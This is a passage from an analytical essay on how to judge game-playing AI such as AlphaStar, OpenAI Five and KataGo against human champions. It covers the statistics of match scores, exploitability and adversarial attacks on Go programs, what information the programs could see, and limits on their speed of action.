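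The ratings are uncertain. Vinyals reports that Blizzard and professional players considered 60 games enough to rate a new professional with an uncertainty of less than 50 points. The version from the middle of training played 60 games with each race, but the final version played only 30. If "uncertainty" means one standard error, the formula above gives about 130 points after 30 games between evenly matched players, and reaching 50 points takes about 200 games. The 59-point difference between AlphaStar's Protoss rating and TLO's is therefore too small to show which was stronger, although the 499-point difference between its Zerg rating and his is too large to be chance.

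The ladder result supports the claim that AlphaStar could compete with professionals, at least as Protoss, but not the claim that it could beat the ten best players. It also does not rule out that a particular player would beat AlphaStar in most games.

### How much a score proves

Suppose a program has the same chance p of winning each game against an opponent, and no game affects any other. The chance that it wins n games in a row is then p^n. If p is low, a long run of wins is unlikely. The usual way to express this is a one-sided 95 percent lower bound, which is the value of p at which the run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

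p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

A program whose chance of winning each game was below the lower bound would produce an unbroken run of wins this long less than one time in twenty. If the program lost a game, the calculation has to include the probability of every result at least as good as the one observed. For a score of 4–1, the bound p is the solution of 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.05.

| Score | Opponent | Lower bound on the chance of winning a game | Chance that an equal player does at least as well |
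|---|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | OG | 0.22 | 25 percent |
| 4–1 | Serral, from forum posts | 0.34 | 19 percent |
| 5–0 | MaNa | 0.55 | 3 percent |
| 10–0 | TLO and MaNa combined | 0.74 | 0.1 percent |

The matches against the strongest opponents provide the weakest statistical evidence. OpenAI Five's 2–0 score against OG is compatible with it losing three games out of four, which would make it about 200 Elo points weaker than OG. Two games are too few to rule this out, though they don't show that OpenAI Five was probably the weaker side. The score against MaNa is just enough to show that AlphaStar was the favorite under the conditions of December 2018. Combining his games with TLO's raises the lower bound on AlphaStar's chance of winning, but treats a Protoss specialist and a Zerg player using Protoss as the same opponent.

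Longer matches can mislead too. A program only as good as its opponent wins at least 7 of 10 games 17 percent of the time. A program that would win 75 percent of its games needs a match of about 23 games for an 80 percent chance of showing that it is the better player. If it would win only 60 percent, it needs about 150. Few matches with professionals have been that long. One exception is the Generals.io program's 189–67 record against the game's strongest player, which puts its true win rate between 68 and 79 percent.

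For AlphaStar's 61 wins in 90 ladder games, the observed win rate is w = 61/90 = 0.68, and the usual approximate 95 percent interval is

w ± 1.96 √(w(1 − w)/90),

which gives 0.58 to 0.77. Solving the Elo formula for the difference in ratings gives the lead that player A needs to win a share w of games against player B:

R_A − R_B = 400 log₁₀(w/(1 − w)).

AlphaStar was about 130 Elo points stronger than its typical opponent in these games, with an interval of about 60 to 210 points, so it was almost certainly better on average than the players it met. These figures combine three separate networks, one for each race. The Terran and Zerg networks each won 18 of 30 games, and the interval for that win rate is 0.42 to 0.78, so either network could have been no better than its opponents.

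### What these calculations leave out

The calculations assume that the same two players meet repeatedly and that neither changes. That was not true of AlphaStar's matches, because MaNa faced a different agent in each of his five December games.

The bound of 0.55 still holds if we apply it to the five agents' average chance of winning. Their chance of winning all five games is the product of their separate chances, which is never larger than the average chance raised to the fifth power. But the bound barely constrains any one agent's chance. If four of them were certain to win, the fifth could have had a 5 percent chance and the whole run would still have had a probability of 5 percent. The bound also applies only to first meetings, so we cannot use it to infer how MaNa would have done in a second or tenth game against the same agent.

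Professionals normally watch recordings of their opponents' earlier games, look for habits and prepare strategies against them. TLO and MaNa had no earlier games to study from the agents they faced, and AlphaStar's ladder opponents did not know they were facing a program. Vinyals and colleagues say they wanted to measure AlphaStar's strength under roughly constant conditions. They acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure" how well people could exploit the program if they played it repeatedly.

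A human who learns during a match can reverse its result. A program might win 80 percent of its games until its opponent discovers a weakness after five games, and 20 percent from then on. On average, a five-game match would end 4–1 to the program and a 25-game match 17–8 to the human. Nobody could predict this reversal from the first five games, because the human would not yet have changed how they played.

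Short matches can also be unfair to the program. MaNa's only victory came in a one-game match. By the same formula, that result shows only that his chance of winning was above 5 percent, so how he won is more informative than the score.

### Strength and exploitability

To express exploitability as a formula, let u(σ, τ) be the chance that a player using strategy σ beats an opponent using strategy τ, and let v be the equilibrium value for the player using σ. Then

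exploitability(σ) = v − min_τ u(σ, τ),

where the minimum is over every strategy the opponent could use. In a game that treats both sides alike, v is one half. An exploitability of zero means that no opponent can do better than break even.

The simplified rush game from the previous section shows that a more exploitable player can win more games against some opponents. The attacker's equilibrium value in that game is 0.55. An attacker who always rushes wins only 30 percent of games against a defender who always builds defenses, so their exploitability is 0.25. The equilibrium attacker, who rushes one time in six, has an exploitability of zero. But against a defender who always grows, the attacker who always rushes wins 80 percent of games and the equilibrium attacker wins only 55 percent.

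Nobody can calculate the minimum for StarCraft II or Dota 2 because there are far too many strategies to check. Researchers can only look for an opponent that does well, by training one or inviting people to try. The opponent's results set a lower limit on the exploitability. If an opponent wins 65 percent of matches in a balanced game, the exploitability is at least 0.15, and a better opponent might raise that limit. A failed search proves much less, since the right strategy may not have occurred to anyone.

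DeepMind made this kind of search part of AlphaStar's training. Its league included exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses. Some, called main exploiters, played against the current main agents. They joined the league when they beat all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games or reached a time limit. The main agents then practiced against them. DeepMind's reason for using exploiters is that someone improving at StarCraft benefits from partners who expose their flaws, even if those partners would not beat everyone.

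Vinyals and colleagues give some evidence that this worked. They counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each agent beat the next at least 70 percent of the time. They found about 3 million in the league that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. The main agents also improved against 17 test strategies kept out of the league, including early flying units and an attack with defensive cannons built near the enemy base. But other programs played all of these strategies, and the exploiters had started from the same human games as the main agents, so people could still find weaknesses that none of the programs had looked for.

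### MaNa's win in the live game

MaNa had five weeks between his defeats and the live game in January 2019. In that game he harassed AlphaStar with small raids to distract it and damage its economy. According to Korzekwa, the agent seemed less able than earlier ones to deal with events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its forces. MaNa noticed that it handled its units badly in response to the raids, and he kept provoking the same mistake. A professional who lost units this way would probably try something else after the second or third raid. The agent's network did not learn during the game, so it could not adapt in this way to correct a mistake left over from training.

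Part of the explanation may be that this agent was much weaker than the ones that had beaten MaNa. It had to control a camera, and it had trained for only as long as the agents that played TLO. In DeepMind's league, those agents lost 94 percent of their games against the ones that later beat MaNa.

But the stronger agents may have had the same flaw. As Korzekwa points out, an agent only learns to answer tactics that other agents use against it, and nobody outside DeepMind knew whether any agent had tried MaNa's raids. The ladder games gave the idea some support. In replays attributed to AlphaStar, the program trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, crowded its units into dangerous bottlenecks and stuck with failing tactics. Lowko, a Dutch commentator who plays in Master League, beat an account he believed was AlphaStar after it flew workers into his base to fight.

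Professionals and researchers still saw weaknesses after the final version had played. MaNa, quoted by DeepMind, said that as a professional he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". In Scientific American, Dave Churchill said one weakness was dealing with strategies that AlphaStar had not seen before. In the forum thread with Serral's score, a user who had watched the replays wrote that a player could lure the program into the same trap repeatedly. These comments do not show that anyone could beat the final version reliably. Testing that would take a long series of games between one prepared professional and one fixed version of AlphaStar, and DeepMind did not publish any such series.

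### OpenAI Five's public trial

OpenAI already knew that a program could beat professionals and still be easy to exploit. In August 2017 its first Dota 2 bot, which played one-on-one, beat several professionals, and a professional called Sumail called it unbeatable. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*, visitors at the world championship played more than 1,000 games against it, trying to win by any means. One trick was to repeatedly attract the computer-controlled soldiers just as they appeared, until dozens were chasing the player. The bot had not encountered anything like this in training and responded poorly. Another player, Pajkatt, beat an earlier version by buying a healing item unusually early, drawing the bot into a fight it predicted it would win, and then restoring his health.

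From April 18 to 21, 2019, a few days after the match with OG, OpenAI ran a public trial of OpenAI Five called OpenAI Five Arena. Berner and colleagues write that beating the champions in one match did not prove that the program could handle everything the Dota community might try, and that they set up Arena to test this. In announcing the trial, OpenAI mentioned the earlier bot's weakness and wrote that it did not know how far OpenAI Five shared it.

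OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4 percent. Those wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, often when they were losing and sometimes right after the draft. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0 percent. No team beat it for the first 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

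Only 29 teams beat the program, and one of them accounted for ten of its 42 defeats. At the program's overall loss rate of 0.6 percent, a team that played 100 games would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of winning ten. This team must have been much stronger than the average team or found a way to beat the program.

Reports disagree about how many other teams won three games in a row. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) states that three did, which doesn't fit the totals. If 29 teams won 42 games and one team won ten, the other 28 shared 32 wins, with at least one each, so at most two can have won three. In GamesBeat's figures, the ten-win team seems to be one of the three that won at least three in a row.

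GamesBeat also gives a win rate of 24 percent for the teams that won at least once, so they must have played about 175 games, or about six each. Winning 24 percent of games is remarkable against this opponent, but it does not show that the program is exploitable in the formal sense, because an unexploitable program could also lose a quarter of its games to a good team. A team would have to win more than half of a long series to show exploitability. The ten-win team may have done so, but neither report gives its losses.

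The trial is good evidence that OpenAI Five had no weakness as easy to exploit as the first bot's. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief technology officer at the time, told GamesBeat that the community had catalogued the program's weaknesses and still found no "easy-to-execute exploits". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the results are consistent with his claim. The players who won were strong, with an average rating of 6,500 on Dota 2's own scale, so the wins did not come from a trick that anyone could copy.

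The trial lasted little more than three days, though, and teams played an average of 2.3 games each. Professional teams with money at stake and a month to prepare would have been a much harder test. OG did not play a longer rematch against the same version, so we don't know whether the champions could have learned to beat it.

### Attacks on Go programs

A weakness in a strong program can stay hidden for years. Go programs had long been beating the best humans when researchers trained another program, called an adversary, specifically to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program stronger than any human. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it and filling its empty points. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group and then surrounds it. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late to save the stones.

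*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attack worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. One of its authors, a Go expert, then learned the method, which a program had discovered, and used it to win convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help. This does not prove that people would have found the weakness by themselves, and many years of human games against Go programs suggest that it was not easy to find.

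KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by training the program on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the fix and found that a retrained adversary won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added positions from this adversary in February 2024, but the researchers trained another that won 56 percent against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was examining 65,536 positions per move. Its exploitability was therefore still at least 0.06. According to the paper, any human could handle the positions in these attacks correctly.

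The repairs made the attack harder, since the original adversary had won more often against versions without this training. They had not removed the weakness by mid-2024. Later versions of KataGo may be more robust, but no published test shows this.

The results against KataGo show that a program can be far stronger than any human in ordinary games and still lose to a person who knows how to exploit a weakness in it. AlphaGo's 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol still stands, because he played a different program and had no such method available. StarCraft II and Dota 2 programs have had much less testing than Go programs, so their records provide little evidence that they lack similar weaknesses.

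### Whether a victory should require robustness

The main reason to require robustness is that people usually take "better than the best humans" to mean that the best humans could not win by trying harder. A weakness also matters more in a fixed program than in a person, because the program will make the same mistake in every game, and once one player has found it, everyone else can use it. Korzekwa argues that the best professionals have too few obvious flaws of this kind to affect their games regularly, and that nobody wins a tournament by making an opponent repeat the same plain mistake.

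Human champions have weaknesses too, but to win a title they only have to beat the players who turn up. If researchers could copy Serral's brain and train a program on millions of games against the copy, they would probably find a strategy that beats him most of the time. Requiring zero exploitability of programs would hold them to a standard that no human player comes close to meeting in a game this complicated, and nobody could ever confirm that a program had met it.

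This reply is a convincing answer to a demand for perfect play, but it does not justify testing a program only against people who have never seen it before. Human champions have to beat opponents who have watched their games and prepared for them, so asking the same of a program holds it to the same standard. Pim Niemeijer played 20 games over three weeks against a fixed version of the Stratego program Ataraxos and won only one. That match was a far better test of how well a program plays against a human who adapts to it than five games against five different agents would be.

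A rule that allows preparation must also specify whether the human may use a computer to prepare. Banning computers would exclude attacks like the one on KataGo, which a program found but a person can carry out. Allowing them makes the test harder than any that human champions faced before their opponents had computer help. Allowing computers makes sense if the question is whether any human can beat the program, and banning them makes sense if the question is whether the program plays better than a champion in an ordinary contest.

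If the laboratory can replace the program after every defeat, the human is also playing against the engineers, and the final score no longer describes a single player. Letting the program train between games still seems fair, because humans learn between games too. One solution is to publish the program's earlier games before a series, keep the program fixed during it, and allow changes only between series.

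## What the machine is allowed to see

Even a long series of games against a champion proves little if the program has information the champion can't get, or can get only with far more effort. AlphaStar won ten games in December 2018 with agents that could read every visible part of the map at once, and the one agent that had to move a camera lost. How much this difference matters depends partly on what people mean by a fair match.

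### What "fair" can mean

According to *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), people usually call a contest unfair when one side gets a large advantage from something that should not affect the game. Chess would be unfair if stronger weightlifters started with better pieces, but people accept that strength helps in weightlifting. The paper lists seven dimensions on which a human and a machine can differ.

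| Dimension | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side perceives | A list of units and their positions, or a picture on a screen |
| Output | How each side acts, and how fast and precisely | Commands sent directly to the game, or a mouse and keyboard |
| Experience | How long each side has played, and under what conditions | Up to 200 years of play for one of the December agents |
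| Knowledge | What each side has learned from others | The library of openings in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer |
| Compute | How much computing power each side has | A graphics processor, or a brain |
| Psychological | Whether emotions and tiredness affect play | Garry Kasparov's need for rest during his match with Deep Blue |
| Common sense | What each side knows about the world outside the game | Knowing that a cracked wall will probably break if you bomb it |

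When people compete, the rules mostly cover input and output, for example through weight classes and bans on performance-enhancing drugs, and everything else counts as skill. We praise a player who has studied more, calculates further ahead or stays calm under pressure, but the same advantages can seem unfair in a machine.

Canaan and colleagues argue that no match can be equal on all seven dimensions. Some dimensions have no common measure. We could compare computing power in watts, but a brain also runs a body, and it is hard to tell how much of its energy goes into the game. Developers could remove other differences only by making the program worse, for example by adding random errors to imitate nerves, but that would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player.

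We could instead give the human the machine's tools, starting with its tables of openings and a spare board for trying out moves. But if we gave the human every tool, the same program would choose the moves for both sides. Taking tools away from the machine has no obvious stopping point either, because a critic can dismiss any method as mere calculation, and then no victory would count. Canaan and colleagues conclude that only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete on completely equal terms, but they do not think this makes the results of unequal matches worthless.

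An opposing view is that the conditions of a contest between different kinds of player must be stated but need not be equal. Vinyals and colleagues, who designed the ladder trial, took a similar approach. They write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between humans and computers. They worked out AlphaStar's conditions with professional players and Blizzard employees, and published them. Unequal conditions can also be more useful. Someone who wants a program to run a power grid would want it to read every instrument at once, even though no human operator could.

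This view has two weaknesses. People repeat a result and forget its conditions, as happened with the 10–1 score, and even a clearly stated condition can turn the contest into a different game. In his 2020 master's thesis, David Choi, who helped design AlphaStar's interface at DeepMind, gives the example of time limits in chess. Without a limit, chess becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, and at one microsecond per move it tests how efficiently someone can write a program. According to Canaan and colleagues, the researchers who set out rules for soccer between robots and humans had the same concern. They wanted to preserve the "essence of the game", so that if the robots won, most people would agree that they had won at soccer.

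The conditions should therefore depend on the claim the match is meant to support. Korzekwa wants to know whether AI can make better decisions than people, and is less interested in whether it can keep track of more things at once, since computers already do that. For a match to support a claim about decisions, the machine's view of the game should be no richer than the human's. The two views don't have to be exactly equal, because if a program wins while seeing clearly less than its opponent, its view of the game cannot explain the win.

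### Seeing the whole map and seeing through the fog

AlphaStar could not see through the fog of war in any of its matches, unlike some of StarCraft II's built-in computer opponents, which Blizzard labels as cheaters. AlphaStar's December agents could, however, see everything visible to their own units and buildings at the same time.

Suppose enemy transport ships fly toward a player's second base while the two armies are fighting elsewhere. Once the ships are within sight of the base, they appear as dots on the overview map in the corner of the screen. A human has to notice the dots and move the camera to identify them, leaving the battle unattended. A December agent would have received the ships' type, position and health along with every detail of the battle. Neither the human nor the agent would have known about the ships if they were out of sight of everything the player owned.

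The December agents therefore had to scout and guess like anyone else. A human could have obtained most of the same information by moving the camera and clicking on units, but this takes time and attention. Professionals take advantage of this by attacking in two places at once, since a human opponent can watch only one. This works much less well against a player who sees both. After his defeats, MaNa told DeepMind he had realized how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

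AlphaStar used hidden information in training. The ladder version learned with the help of an estimate of who was winning, based on both players' observations. The program did not need this estimate to play, so it had no access to its opponents' observations in matches.

### From raw data to a camera in front of the screen

The table orders the possible inputs from the most to the least convenient for the machine.

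| Input | What the machine is spared | Where it was used |
|---|---|---|
| Raw interface for the whole visible map | Recognizing objects, moving a camera, dividing its attention | AlphaStar in December 2018; OpenAI Five |
| Raw interface with a camera restriction | Recognizing objects; remembering or working out some details | AlphaStar in January 2019 and on the ladder |
| Screen pixels | Blurred vision at the edges, moving its eyes | Programs for Atari games, among others |
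| Physical camera pointed at a monitor | Some limits of the human eye, depending on the camera | Elon Musk's proposal for Grok 5 |

The December agents received a list of visible units across the whole map, along with their properties, so they never had to work out from a picture which of two overlapping soldiers was damaged. DeepMind argued that the agents still had an implicit focus of attention, because they "switched context" about 30 times per minute, much like TLO and MaNa. But a human who switches to the base stops seeing the battle, while the agents kept receiving information about both. Korzekwa notes that the whole-map view made it easier to control units in several places at once, which AlphaStar did to great effect against MaNa.

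OpenAI Five had a similar advantage in Dota 2. It could read figures such as attack strength for every unit in sight, while a human would have to click on the units one at a time. Its five networks also shared their observations. Human teammates share vision under the game's rules, but each looks at a separate screen and has to tell the others about anything they have missed. A Motherboard article quoted by Canaan and colleagues compared the program to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". OpenAI hid information that humans could not have seen, but it did not limit the program to a camera view.

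The ladder version of AlphaStar used a raw interface with a camera restricted to a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units, about 4 percent of a 128 by 128 map. For enemy units outside the rectangle, the program received only their position, their owner and whether they were currently visible or had been seen earlier. This is roughly what a human can read from the overview map. The interface included cloaked units, which are almost invisible, only if they were inside the rectangle.

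Moving the camera also used some of the program's limited actions. The ladder version could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, or 264 per minute. Moving its camera 30 times per minute, as often as the December agents switched context, would have used about 11 percent of that limit. Having to remember what was happening outside the camera's view may have been a greater burden.

Even with the restriction, AlphaStar's view differed from a human's. The program received exact values for things that people have to remember or infer, such as a visible enemy's armor upgrades and the time until a unit could attack again. It could also detect units hidden behind other units. Vinyals and colleagues describe the camera limit only for details of enemy units, so the program apparently had full information about its own army at all times. Every dot on the overview map was an entry in its list, so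 it could not overlook one as a busy human can.

DeepMind said that the ladder version played under "professionally approved conditions". The published approval came from TLO, who said the program no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places, and that this felt fair and more human. His experience is good evidence that the camera limited the program in practice. But he had advised DeepMind on these conditions and co-authored the AlphaStar paper, so his approval was not independent.

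**Screen pixels.** A program that works from pixels has to recognize units, read numbers and click on things to learn more about them. It still sees differently from people. The human eye has a blind spot and sees sharply only near the center of its gaze, while a program can process the whole image at the same resolution. It can also measure more accurately whether an enemy is within range of a spell. Humans have the advantage of common sense. In an unfamiliar game, a person will guess that they should collect a coin, attack a spider and avoid a fire.

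Canaan and colleagues argue against requiring AI to play from pixels in games research. If researchers had to solve computer vision first, they would have to put off work on planning and strategy, the parts that make these games interesting. Most people also don't think of recognizing patterns of pixels as expert play. This is a good argument about how to organize research, but it does not settle what a criterion should require. A forecaster who wants to know when a machine will be able to play at an ordinary computer and beat a champion has good reason to require pixels.

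With **a camera pointed at a monitor**, the program also has to cope with reflections, blur and the delay before an image reaches it. Requiring a camera would add little in board games. A person entered Lee Sedol's moves into AlphaGo and placed its stones on the board, and replacing that person with a camera and a robot arm would not have made AlphaGo a better Go player. In StarCraft II, the physical equipment could change the result. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Korzekwa's article discussed a fight that AlphaStar won with units that would normally lose to their opponents. The commenter thought a robot that had to look at a real screen and switch between groups of units to check their health would probably not have controlled them well enough to win.

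### How much the camera restriction mattered

DeepMind tested the effect of the camera by training two new agents against its league for seven days. One used the raw interface, which covers the whole map, and the other had to move a camera. The camera agent learned more slowly at first but ended up "almost as strong" as the other, with an internal rating above 7,000. DeepMind took this as evidence that AlphaStar had beaten TLO and MaNa by making better decisions, not because of the raw interface.

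In *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), players on the StarCraft site TL.net argued about the size of the difference between the two versions. One user called it insignificant, at about 200 rating points. Another replied that the ratings came from DeepMind's internal league and that the camera agent had lost its first game against a human. Under Blizzard's model, a player with a 200-point lead wins 64 percent of games. That is a clear advantage, but far too small to explain why one version won all ten of its games and the other lost its only game.

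The internal ratings may also understate how much the camera matters against people. The league consisted largely of agents that could see the whole map. Attacking in two places to overload an opponent's attention works poorly against such agents, so the league's members probably had little reason to learn this tactic. A camera agent could then get a high rating without facing the kind of pressure a professional would put on it.

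Vinyals and colleagues later found that the camera view reduced performance. They compared how often agents trained only to imitate humans beat the Elite bot, a computer opponent that comes with the game. The size of the effect may be different for fully trained agents playing professionals.

Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar lost to MaNa in January mainly because of the camera and the agent's short training, but he does not rule out that it had always had flaws a skilled human could exploit. With the camera, the agent had to remember what it could no longer see, which could explain its trouble with events on opposite sides of the map. The ladder version made mistakes similar to the one MaNa exploited, which may point to a lasting flaw, but Korzekwa could not tell whether they came from a general problem or from too little training.

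One game is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, but DeepMind could have tested them. It had trained a whole-map agent for seven days, the same length of time as the camera agent. If MaNa had played a series against each, a large difference between the scores would have suggested that the camera was the cause. If he had beaten both easily, short training or a lasting flaw would have been a more likely cause. DeepMind did not report any such series.

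Most of the people Korzekwa surveyed in early 2019 thought the camera was important. They rated 12 factors that might have decided the matches with MaNa, and ranked the camera and AlphaStar's peak speed highest. But only 20 responses were usable, and on average the respondents rated their own knowledge of StarCraft II at 4.6 out of 10.

The ladder trial shows that a program could reach Grandmaster level with a camera restriction, but not how much stronger AlphaStar would have been without one, because DeepMind also tightened the speed limits and had the program play all three races. The restriction probably weakened AlphaStar, perhaps a good deal against professionals who knew how to exploit it. The December scores are therefore weak evidence of how the same agents would have done with a human's view of the map.

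### Playing from the screen alone

None of the programs in the StarCraft and Dota 2 matches of 2017 to 2019 worked from screen pixels. Korzekwa asked his respondents when a program would be clearly better than the best StarCraft II players while using only pixels and acting at human speed. Their median answer of two years, or early 2021, was too optimistic, since Metaculus found that no AI had beaten any of the ten best players by November 2023.

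Researchers had been training programs to play Atari games from pixels for years before 2019. An Atari picture has 210 by 160 pixels, each in one of 128 colors, and the program chooses among 18 actions. An ordinary high-definition monitor shows about 60 times as many pixels, and a StarCraft II player has vastly more actions to choose from. DeepMind had also trained agents to play a version of the shooting game Quake III from pixels. After practicing that one game for a very long time, they won more often than strong human players.

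General-purpose models did much worse when they played unfamiliar games from the screen. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models that process both images and text on ten popular games from the 1990s. The models received only the picture and a description of the goals and controls. The best one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48 percent of the benchmark. The games kept running while the models decided what to do, which was a major problem, but even when the games paused for them, the best score was only 1.6 percent. Models have improved a great deal since, so these scores are a poor guide to their abilities in late 2026.

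*Lumine* (Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program designed to avoid such delays. It processes the screen five times per second, produces 30 keyboard and mouse commands per second, and stops to reason in words only when it needs to. After training on human play of Genshin Impact, an adventure game with real-time combat, it completed a storyline of about five hours roughly as efficiently as human players. This shows that a program can play a fast modern game for hours from the screen alone. But the game's computer-controlled enemies do not study a player's weaknesses, so the result is weak evidence of how such a program would do against a professional team.

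A screen-only condition therefore tests several abilities at once. To beat T1, a program would have to recognize what was happening, respond in time and play better than the champions. If it lost, the cause might be slow image processing, and the result alone would not show whether its strategy was good.

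## How fast and how precisely the machine may act

A program that sees no more than its opponent can still win by acting faster, because extra orders in a battle can make up for a smaller army or a worse plan.

Suppose ten soldiers fight ten identical soldiers. Each soldier can take 10 points of damage and deals 1 point per second. One player lets the soldiers choose their own targets, and they spread their fire evenly. The other player orders the whole army to shoot one enemy at a time, which kills one enemy per second and wins the battle in ten seconds. The losing army deals 10 + 9 + 8 + ... + 1 = 55 points of damage, or 5.5 points to each opponent, which kills nobody. Even eight soldiers concentrating their fire would beat ten spreading theirs, again without a loss. They would need 12.5 seconds, and their player would have to give ten accurate orders in that time, or 48 per minute for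 this one task.

Professionals concentrate their fire too, and real battles involve units with different ranges and abilities. But players can give only a limited number of accurate orders during a fight, which limits how far they can take such tactics, especially when they must also manage their bases.

TLO saw the program use more varied strategies soon after DeepMind tightened its speed limits. He told Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* that the earlier style was "a little bit degenerate". The program had often favored a single type of unit and ended the game with one perfectly executed attack. DeepMind also changed other parts of the training, so the limits may not explain all of the difference.

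### Why average APM misleads

Vinyals and colleagues wrote in 2017 that people typically make between 30 and 300 actions per minute (APM), with better players making more, and that professionals often spike above 500. Many of these actions achieve nothing. Players can assign units or buildings to a key as a control group, and in quiet moments professionals often switch rapidly between groups without giving any orders. Korzekwa padded his own play with extra actions in a game against StarCraft II's built-in opponent. He averaged 130 APM, compared with 50 in an ordinary game earlier that day, and did about equally well in both.

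Other actions are useful but take almost no effort. Korzekwa examined ten seconds in which Serral made about 100 actions, a rate of 600 APM. About a third of them came from holding down a key to order new units. With the right settings, a keyboard can repeat a command more than 100 times per second, or 6,000 per minute. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) describes an interface that imitates this by letting a program repeat some commands up to four times in a single step of the game. At 22.4 steps per second, that allows up to 5,376 commands per minute.

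StarCraft II also reports effective actions per minute, a count meant to exclude commands that change nothing. Vinyals and colleagues published both counts for AlphaStar's final version and for human players on the ladder.

| Race | AlphaStar, all actions | Humans, all actions | AlphaStar, effective actions | Humans, effective actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 183 | 174 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 187 | 165 |
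| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 211 | 205 |

With every race, the humans were faster than AlphaStar when all actions are counted, but AlphaStar was slightly faster when only effective actions are counted. The effective count excludes about 30 to 35 percent of the humans' actions and about 9 to 19 percent of AlphaStar's.

The effective count is also flawed, because it apparently includes repeated commands from keys that players hold down. The highest figure for a human Zerg player is 4,166 effective actions per minute, or 69 per second, which is faster than anyone can press separate keys. Vinyals and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's peaks were well below those of humans, but this is weak evidence that it had no advantage in speed, because easy repeated commands inflate the human peaks.

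### Korzekwa's replay analysis

StarCraft II saves each game as a replay, a list of every command both players gave. Korzekwa used these files to compare AlphaStar's speed with that of professionals. He asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name the fastest professionals, then found 51 replays of tournament games that included at least one of them. He left out files that were too old to open and games that repeated players, maps or race pairings he already had, and he stopped once he seemed to have enough data. This left 15 replays, to which he added the five games MaNa lost to AlphaStar in December 2018.

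He divided each game into five-second bins and noted each player's three highest peaks. He then watched those moments to judge whether the player was mainly fighting. Many of the peaks came at quieter times, so he also recorded two to four five-second periods of combat for each player.

The second game against MaNa shows why he separated the two. MaNa averaged 270 APM and AlphaStar 180, and their highest five-second peaks were 615 and 495. These figures seem to support DeepMind's claim that AlphaStar played at human speed, but MaNa reached his peaks early in the game, while switching between his workers and his main building. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game. It kept its army bunched together while moving into MaNa's base, picked off his most vulnerable units, lifted others off the ground to disable them, and then attacked his workers. It also gave a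 few orders to keep production going at its own base.

| Five-second peaks | APM | Actions in five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| MaNa in game 2, outside combat | 615 | 51 |
| AlphaStar in game 2, in combat | 495 | 41 |
| Professionals outside combat, frequent peaks | 550 to 600 | 46 to 50 |
| Professionals in combat, most peaks | 200 to 350 | 17 to 29 |
| Lowest combat peak of a winning professional | 215 | 18 |

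Some human players peaked above 350 actions per minute (APM) in combat, but those peaks tended to include repeated clicks or orders to produce units. Korzekwa could not say with confidence that any professional had exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat without such actions. AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 APM or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa found 14 cases in which it averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat, and six in which it stayed above 500 APM for more than five seconds. It did this without clicking inaccurately, repeating commands needlessly or switching between control groups.

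He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, and that AlphaStar probably won because of it. He also thought this was harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics assumed.

Korzekwa lists several weaknesses in his method. The people he asked may have overlooked some fast players. He decided by eye which moments counted as combat, and he is not an expert at the game. His software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters when each bin lasts only five seconds. The bin length was somewhat arbitrary, and the software ignored some actions, including camera movements.

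Some of these errors probably make the humans look faster than they were. If the software put a burst of production orders in the middle of a battle, it raised the player's apparent combat speed. Korzekwa also looked for unusually fast professionals, so a typical one would probably have been further behind AlphaStar. Leaving out camera movements makes the humans look slower, because they had to make them and the December agents did not. But including those movements would not show that people could give accurate combat orders at 500 APM.

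There is therefore good evidence that AlphaStar fought faster than MaNa, but weaker evidence that it won because of its speed. DeepMind could have tested this directly by limiting the same agents to 350 APM in combat and having them play MaNa again. The ladder trial could not isolate the effect of speed, because DeepMind changed several other conditions at the same time.

### What a speed limit has to cover

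A criterion can limit a program's average rate of action, its rate over a few seconds, its reaction delay and its pointing accuracy. A program that meets one of these limits can still have a large advantage over a human player in the other three areas.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | Total actions in a game | Saving actions for a very fast burst in battle |
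| Rate in a short window | Bursts longer than the window | A brief burst within the window |
| Reaction delay | Responses to something new | Many actions per second, each responding to slightly old information |
| Pointing accuracy | Exact clicks on small or distant targets | Fast commands that need little aim |

AlphaStar's ladder limit of 22 actions in five seconds equals 264 per minute, but a limit of 264 per minute averaged over the whole game would be much looser. It would allow 2,640 actions in a ten-minute game, so a program could make 100 per minute for nine minutes and still have 1,740 left for a battle in the tenth. That would be 29 per second, more than one for every step of the game. With the five-second limit, the program could make only 264 actions in that last minute, because it can't save unused actions for later.

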